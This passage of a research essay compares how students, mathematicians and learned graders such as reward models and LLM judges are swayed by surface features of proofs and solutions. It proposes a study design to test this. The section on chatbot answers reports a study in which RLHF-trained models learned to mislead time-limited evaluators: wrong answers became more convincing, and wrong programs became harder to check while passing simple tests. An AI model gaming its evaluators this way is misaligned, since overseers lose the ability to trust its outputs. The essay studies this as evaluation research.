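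Some of Weber's mathematicians said they skim a whole proof before reading it closely. The eye-tracking data don't support this for short proofs, since mathematicians first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time. One of the eye-tracked mathematicians said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. Weber may still be right that structure came first, because a reader can often identify a proof's structure from its opening lines.

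### Disagreements between mathematicians

Across the two studies, 20 mathematicians judged the argument with the missing step. Seven accepted it, 12 rejected it and one couldn't decide. Weber's participants all noticed the gap and knew a theorem that fills it, which says that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. They disagreed about whether a student in an introductory course could use that theorem without mentioning it.

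The mathematicians split six to six on argument 5. One who rejected it objected that the proof doesn't define $e$ or the logarithm, so a reader can't tell what it assumes. They disagreed about how much a proof must spell out, and the right answer depends partly on who will read it.

Other objections concerned style. One mathematician judged argument 2 invalid because its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. One of Weber's participants rejected the same proof because its opening lines were awkwardly presented. A reader who must choose between "valid" and "invalid" cannot record that a proof is correct but badly written, so these verdicts may overstate the disagreement about its logic.

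A larger survey found much more agreement. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

Experts also consider who wrote a proof. Six of Weber's eight experts said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Some said they would work hard to understand a strange step by a colleague but assume the same step by a student was wrong. They were describing their own habits, and nobody tested these accounts by changing the name on a proof.

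### Algebra and layout as signs of a good proof

Younger students seem to have learned that algebra earns marks. Healy and Hoyles (2000), in *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in England and Wales. Many chose an algebraic argument when asked which would get the best mark, and Inglis and Alcock note that they did so even when the algebra made no mathematical sense. For their own use, the pupils preferred non-algebraic arguments that they could evaluate and that explained the result. The most successful pupils wrote their proofs in everyday language.

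The survey measured what the pupils thought teachers reward, which might not match how teachers mark. The pupils didn't necessarily find the nonsensical algebra convincing themselves. But a pupil who writes for marks may well include algebra that adds nothing to the argument.

Layout affects some adults' judgements too. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs. This is clearer evidence of judging by form than the time students spend on formulae, because the same argument can appear in either layout.

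Students can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Weber also summarises a study in which he and Alcock gave 13 undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

### Training people to explain each step

If students overlook the links between lines, training them to look for those links might help. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, tested a short booklet designed to do this. According to a guide from Loughborough University, the booklet teaches students to question their understanding of each statement and relate it to other statements and to what they already know. It also distinguishes a real explanation from a paraphrase or a remark such as "I follow that".

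In the first of three experiments, trained students gave better explanations and scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones. In the second experiment, the training also made students shift their attention around a proof more often. In the third, students received a 15-minute version of the training in a lecture, and the benefit persisted over time.

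The training therefore improves understanding of a proof, but these experiments did not test whether it helps students reject a flawed one. There is some reason to think it would, because Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found that people's eye movements hardly differed whether they were trying to understand a proof or assess its validity. But people can read in the same way and still miss an error, so someone needs to repeat the training experiment with flawed proofs, such as the one for the converse.

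Spending longer reading is unlikely to have the same effect. In *How do Undergraduates Read Mathematical Texts?*, Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis had 38 students read a textbook section on graph theory and then take a test. Reading times ranged from 13 to 35 minutes and had almost no correlation with test scores (−0.08). Ready-made explanations can even do harm. According to Oxford University Press' *How do people read mathematics?*, students who used multimedia guides to proofs remembered less afterwards.

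### What essay markers attend to

People can reasonably disagree more about the quality of an essay than about whether a proof is correct. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without giving them criteria. The readers gave 94% of the essays at least seven different grades. They fell into groups that cared most about different qualities, including ideas, organisation, wording and errors in spelling and grammar.

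In *How Characteristics of Student Essays Influence Teachers' Evaluations* (1979), Sarah Freedman tested what affects teachers' scores by rewriting essays to make their content, organisation, sentence structure or mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) stronger or weaker. Content had the largest effect on the scores, followed by organisation. Mechanics and sentence structure mattered mainly when the organisation was already strong.

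Rezaei and Lovorn reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reliability and Validity of Rubrics for Assessment through Writing* (2010). They wrote two answers to a social science question. One was well written but didn't fully answer the question, while the other answered every part but contained many errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation. The mechanics influenced the markers more than the content did, even when they had a rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that a rubric may not help unless markers are well trained to use it.

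Experience doesn't always shift markers' attention from language to argument. In *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (2010), Khaled Barkaoui compared 31 novice and 29 experienced markers of essays by learners of English. The experienced markers gave more weight to linguistic accuracy and less to argumentation than the novices did. This isn't a mistake in a language test, where accuracy is part of what markers should assess, but it would be a fault in marking history essays or proofs.

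### People who compare chatbot answers

Reward models often learn from the choices of paid annotators, who compare two answers and may have only a few minutes for each pair. Researchers have tested how much fluent writing misleads them.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) collected ratings of machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Marking down a very short answer can be fair, because it may leave out something useful, but preferring a false answer to an ungrammatical one is harder to justify.

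Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied the assertiveness and complexity of answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. This is more troubling than a preference for a confident tone, because the tone also distorted a separate judgement about accuracy. Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately may therefore not remove the influence of style.

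Style can also make one model appear to match another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models learned its style much better than its content. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of abilities such as factual knowledge.

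Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a policy trained on rewards based on human approval became more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that time-limited human evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Neat presentation can't be the whole explanation, since the wrong programs became harder to read and check, and often passed the simple tests that evaluators tried.

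A reward model trained on such choices learns the annotators' mistakes too. Taking the majority of several verdicts makes labels more accurate only where each annotator is more often right than wrong. Suppose a developer hired people who judged proofs like the first-year students, of whom 61% accepted the proof of the converse. If three of them voted independently, the majority would wrongly accept it 66% of the time. If each of the three instead rejected it 80% of the time, the majority would accept it only 10% of the time.

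Annotators of mathematics may be much better at checking proofs than first-year students. But if the same annotators label both the training and test data, a reward model that has learned to accept proofs of the converse will be scored as correct for doing so.

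## Do learned graders resemble human novices?

Many first-year students accept a proof of a theorem's converse as a proof of the theorem. A reward model trained on the choices of annotators who make this mistake will probably make it too. Learned graders and novices might therefore make the same mistakes for similar reasons. In the strongest version of the comparison, both respond to features that usually accompany good work and miss the relations that make it good, such as the link between a proof and the theorem it is meant to prove.

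### The case for the comparison

Novices and graders can both learn from examples in which a superficial cue and a substantive one occur together. A student whose homework on springs always needs conservation of energy can do well by applying it whenever a spring appears. A grader trained on data where only the right answers are neatly formatted can fit its labels by counting headings. These shortcuts cause mistakes only when one cue appears without the other.

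Learned graders and human novices can also both reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues found that LLM judges often reach the experts' verdict without giving the experts' reasons. In the study that Weber summarises, most of the undergraduates who rejected a flawed proof had no legitimate mathematical reason for doing so.

Models may share particular shortcuts with people. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the daters' attraction to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the human raters both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words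 weakly predicted attraction.

If learned graders resemble human novices, their errors should concentrate on answers whose form and soundness conflict, and more competent graders should make fewer of these errors. Learned graders should also often accept a good solution to the wrong question.

### How the predictions fare

*RM-Bench* supports the first prediction: the best reward model of 2024 did much worse when the wrong response had the fancier style than when the styles matched. However, this prediction isn't specific to novices. The two-weight grader in the Bradley–Terry example makes the same kind of error, though it has nothing else in common with a student. Any system that learns from data in which two features occur together can fail on data in which they don't.

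Graders also make many errors that have little to do with form. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students, using reference solutions and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best judge matched the expert's score exactly 37.9% of the time, while a second human marker did so for 82% of a random sample of 50 answers.

To test whether untidy presentation caused the errors, the researchers took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format. Gemini still misjudged 64 of them by that much. The new format may explain little of the improvement in the other eight, because the researchers had chosen answers with large grading errors, some of which would probably have shrunk on a second marking anyway.

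The evidence on competence is mixed. Newer reward models resist fancy wrong answers better than older ones, but the largest Qwen2.5 judges accepted more near-empty replies than the mid-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges fail differently at each size:

- The smallest model rejects replies because they look different from the reference answer.
- Slightly larger models accept loose resemblances.
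- Mid-sized models compare the two accurately.
- The largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer.

Novices can't make the last mistake if they can't solve the problem. This account is still speculative. Removing the question, which should stop a judge from solving the problem itself, also helped the mid-sized 7-billion-parameter judge. Its false positive rate fell from 22.1% to 6.1% on MATH and from 15.2% to 2.3% on NaturalReasoning. Either smaller judges also solve problems themselves, or removing the question helps for another reason.

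The human evidence for the third prediction is that first-year students often accepted a proof of the converse, which closely resembles the theorem. The graders that Xu and colleagues tested could often choose good solutions without seeing the question. This resembles the students' mistake only loosely, because the experiments on graders mostly deleted the question or swapped in an unrelated one. Few students would accept a solution about a man walking to work as an answer to a question about a rope.

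In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, the Qwen process reward model (PRM) lowered its score much more when only the question's numbers changed than when the whole question changed. One would expect almost the opposite from a student. None of these experiments gave a grader a sound proof of the converse, which would be the closest equivalent to the students' task.

### Three meanings of "surface"

The comparison also depends on using one word for different things.

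| Research | What "surface" refers to | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting physics problems | Objects and terms in the problem | Grouping two pulley problems that need different laws |
| Checking proofs | Formulae and calculations | Checking the algebra but missing that the proof establishes the converse |
| Testing graders | Length, layout and tone of the solution | Preferring a polished wrong solution to a plain right one |

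A person could make one of these mistakes without the others. A reader who checks every formula and ignores the headings is a surface reader in the second sense but not in the third. The two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested come close to this, since they were unaffected by rewording but missed some false assumptions. By contrast, most of the reward models that Zang and colleagues tested on chat questions became less confident when the wording changed. Graders therefore differ too much for one human comparison to fit them all.

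Some of the learned graders' mistakes look more like an expert's than a novice's. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two points. In 20 of them, the main problem was that the model was more lenient than the human marker about gaps in the logic. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, the mathematicians were also more lenient than the students about the proof with a missing step. A reader who knows how to fill a gap may not count it against the writer.

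*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models told to reason as novices wrote smooth, coherent solutions without a beginner's hesitation or partial understanding. The study compares this to the "expert blind spot", in which experts leave out the difficulties a learner would have.

### GPT-5's card sort

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer gave a language model a version of the original sorting task. The original cards were unavailable, so he used 60 multiple-choice questions from the final exams of a two-semester physics course he had taught in 2008 and 2009. He uploaded them all at once and asked GPT-5 Thinking to sort them by similarity of solution, as Chi and colleagues had asked their participants to do.

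The model made 18 categories, including "Energy / Work / Power", "Momentum & collisions" and "Circuits", though one held only an administrative item with no physics. Kortemeyer concluded that the categories reflected solution methods and were not those of a novice. The model answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly. When asked to act like an undergraduate on a separate problem about an elevator, it used a more casual tone but hardly changed its method.

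The sort rules out the crudest novice pattern, such as one pile for cars and another for graphs, but it doesn't show that the model sorts as a physicist would. Kortemeyer tested one model, judged its categories alone, and had no students or physicists sort the same questions. Many of the categories are also ordinary course topics, so a student who sorted by textbook chapter could produce much the same piles. "Circuits", for example, names both the objects in a problem and a set of methods for solving it. A better test would use problems like the two about a man on a rope, which share a scene but need different laws.

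### Separating wording from meaning

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, tried to measure separately how much a question's meaning and its wording affect a model's answer. They tested 12 language models on arithmetic, word problems, word puzzles, logic and common sense. For each question that a model answered correctly, they made two edits. In "What is 50 times 20?", one edit hides the 50, which changes what the question asks. The other hides the word "is", which doesn't. For other tasks, they rephrased the question to change or preserve its meaning. They then estimated

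$$\text{surface effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{wording edit}),$$

$$\text{deep effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{meaning edit}) - \text{surface effect}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because changing a question's meaning requires changing its wording. If hiding the number changed 90% of a model's answers and hiding "is" changed 20%, the surface effect would be 0.20 and the deep effect would be 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

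The deep effect was positive for most models and rose with accuracy. The GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on wording. Open models such as Llama were more sensitive to wording, though less so as they got larger. One small Llama model had a negative deep effect on a logic task, and fine-tuning it on that task raised the effect. These results are evidence against the view that language models respond only to surface patterns, and are consistent with the prediction that competence reduces surface errors.

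However, the deep effect is only weak evidence of understanding. A model that changes its answer when the 50 disappears has used the number, but it may not understand the problem. Also, one of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the rephrased questions. Most importantly, the models were answering questions, not grading answers, and a model that responds to the meaning of a question may still respond to the style of someone else's answer.

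In a further experiment, more relevant to graders, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 to detect toxic comments, using training sets in which mentions of identity were increasingly correlated with toxicity. On test comments that fitted the correlation, accuracy stayed high while the deep effect fell. A grader could likewise stay accurate on ordinary solutions while relying more and more on their tidiness.

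### Having knowledge and using it

Marking requires a grader to apply what it knows to someone else's work. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models solve problems and choose the better of two responses to each one. On problems a model had solved correctly, it still chose the wrong response 14.9% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the model.

These error rates are high, since guessing would be wrong half the time. Qwen2.5-7B chose wrongly on 33.7% of the MATH problems it had solved. If it chose correctly whenever it used its ability to solve the problem and guessed otherwise, it used that ability on about a third of them ($1 - 2 \times 0.337 \approx 0.33$). The true share may be higher, because a model sometimes solves a problem by luck and can't do so again.

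When the prompt supplied the correct answer, all the models judged correctly about 95% of the time. They could evidently compare responses with a known answer but often failed to work out that answer while judging. Sun and colleagues then trained a judge to solve each problem before judging, and rewarded both the solution and the verdict. On problems the judge could solve, this reduced the error rate by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% for training on verdicts alone. Zhou's judge also accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to give its own answer first.

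This is probably the closest parallel with human novices. In Selden and Selden's study, only two students recognized that one of the proofs proved the converse, and both had already proved the theorem themselves. Some students Mason and Singh interviewed sorted problems under "friction" even though they knew that Newton's second law would solve them. But professors in the same study corrected their own sorting errors when asked to outline a solution, so novices aren't the only people who fail to use what they know.

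Extra work while marking doesn't always help, either. Mao and colleagues added a verification step to Gemini 3 Pro's instructions, and the share of answers it misjudged by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The model already had a reference solution, so it probably had trouble applying the marking scheme to unfamiliar reasoning, and solving the problem again wouldn't fix that.

### A direct test

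Researchers could test the comparison by having students, experts and learned graders mark the same solutions. They might start with 24 problems in first-year physics and mathematics, and write a sound and a flawed solution to each, with a plain and a polished version of both. The flaws should include slips in calculation, missing steps, proofs of the converse, and correct formulae used under the wrong principle, such as setting $mg$ equal to $kx$ for the falling block. Independent experts would check that polishing had not changed the reasoning. Each person would see only one of the four solutions to each problem.

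Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer point out in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that how well a study can tell experts from novices depends heavily on the problems it uses. A pilot study could identify problems that separate the two groups, but the main study would then need new participants, because some problems will have separated the pilot groups only by chance. The main study should also include some unselected problems, to show how often these mistakes occur in ordinary work.

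The main test should leave out marking schemes and reference answers. *Novices Perform Like Experts on a Closed Card Sort* found that novices tended to match experts when given the categories, but not when they had to make their own. A marking scheme could likewise hide differences between graders and experts. The study would also need real students, since language models imitate novices poorly.

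A learned grader can be as inaccurate as a first-year student while making different mistakes, so accuracy alone wouldn't show whether learned graders resemble novices. The explanations considered so far predict different patterns of mistakes.

| Explanation of a grader's errors | Flawed solutions it should accept most often |
|---|---|
| It judges like a first-year student | Proofs of the converse and correct formulae used under the wrong principle |
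| It rewards polish | Polished versions, whatever the flaw |
| It solves the problem and fills in what is missing | Solutions with gaps, on problems it can solve |
| It lacks the necessary knowledge | Any kind of flaw, on problems it can't solve |

Researchers could then calculate how closely a grader's acceptance rates on each solution follow those of the students and those of the experts. Comparing one half of the students with the other would show how much agreement to expect between markers of the same kind. Pita proposes checking whether a model applies a theoretical definition by having it test each part of the definition separately and cite evidence from the text. A similar method would help here, in which markers could say what the solution had to establish and then identify the first line that fails.

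The study would need more people than most of the earlier experiments had. Suppose polish raises the share of flawed solutions that students accept from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

judgements of flawed solutions in each style, if the judgements are independent. If each student marks six polished and six plain flawed solutions, 64 students would be enough.

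The same participants could also sort the problems, which would show whether people who sort by principle are better at finding flaws. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* describes a set of cards designed to distinguish sorting by type of organism from sorting by deeper features. *Thinking Like a Chemist* introduces a measure that compares one person's sort with those of faculty and novices, and researchers could also apply it to a grader's sort.

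A second round could test whether students and graders fail for the same reason. Half the students would solve each problem before marking it, and the graders would do the same in half of their runs. If this helped both groups reject the same flawed solutions, a plausible explanation would be that both had failed to use knowledge they already had. If it helped the students but the graders still accepted polished, incorrect solutions to problems they had just solved, the two groups would be reaching similar verdicts for different reasons.
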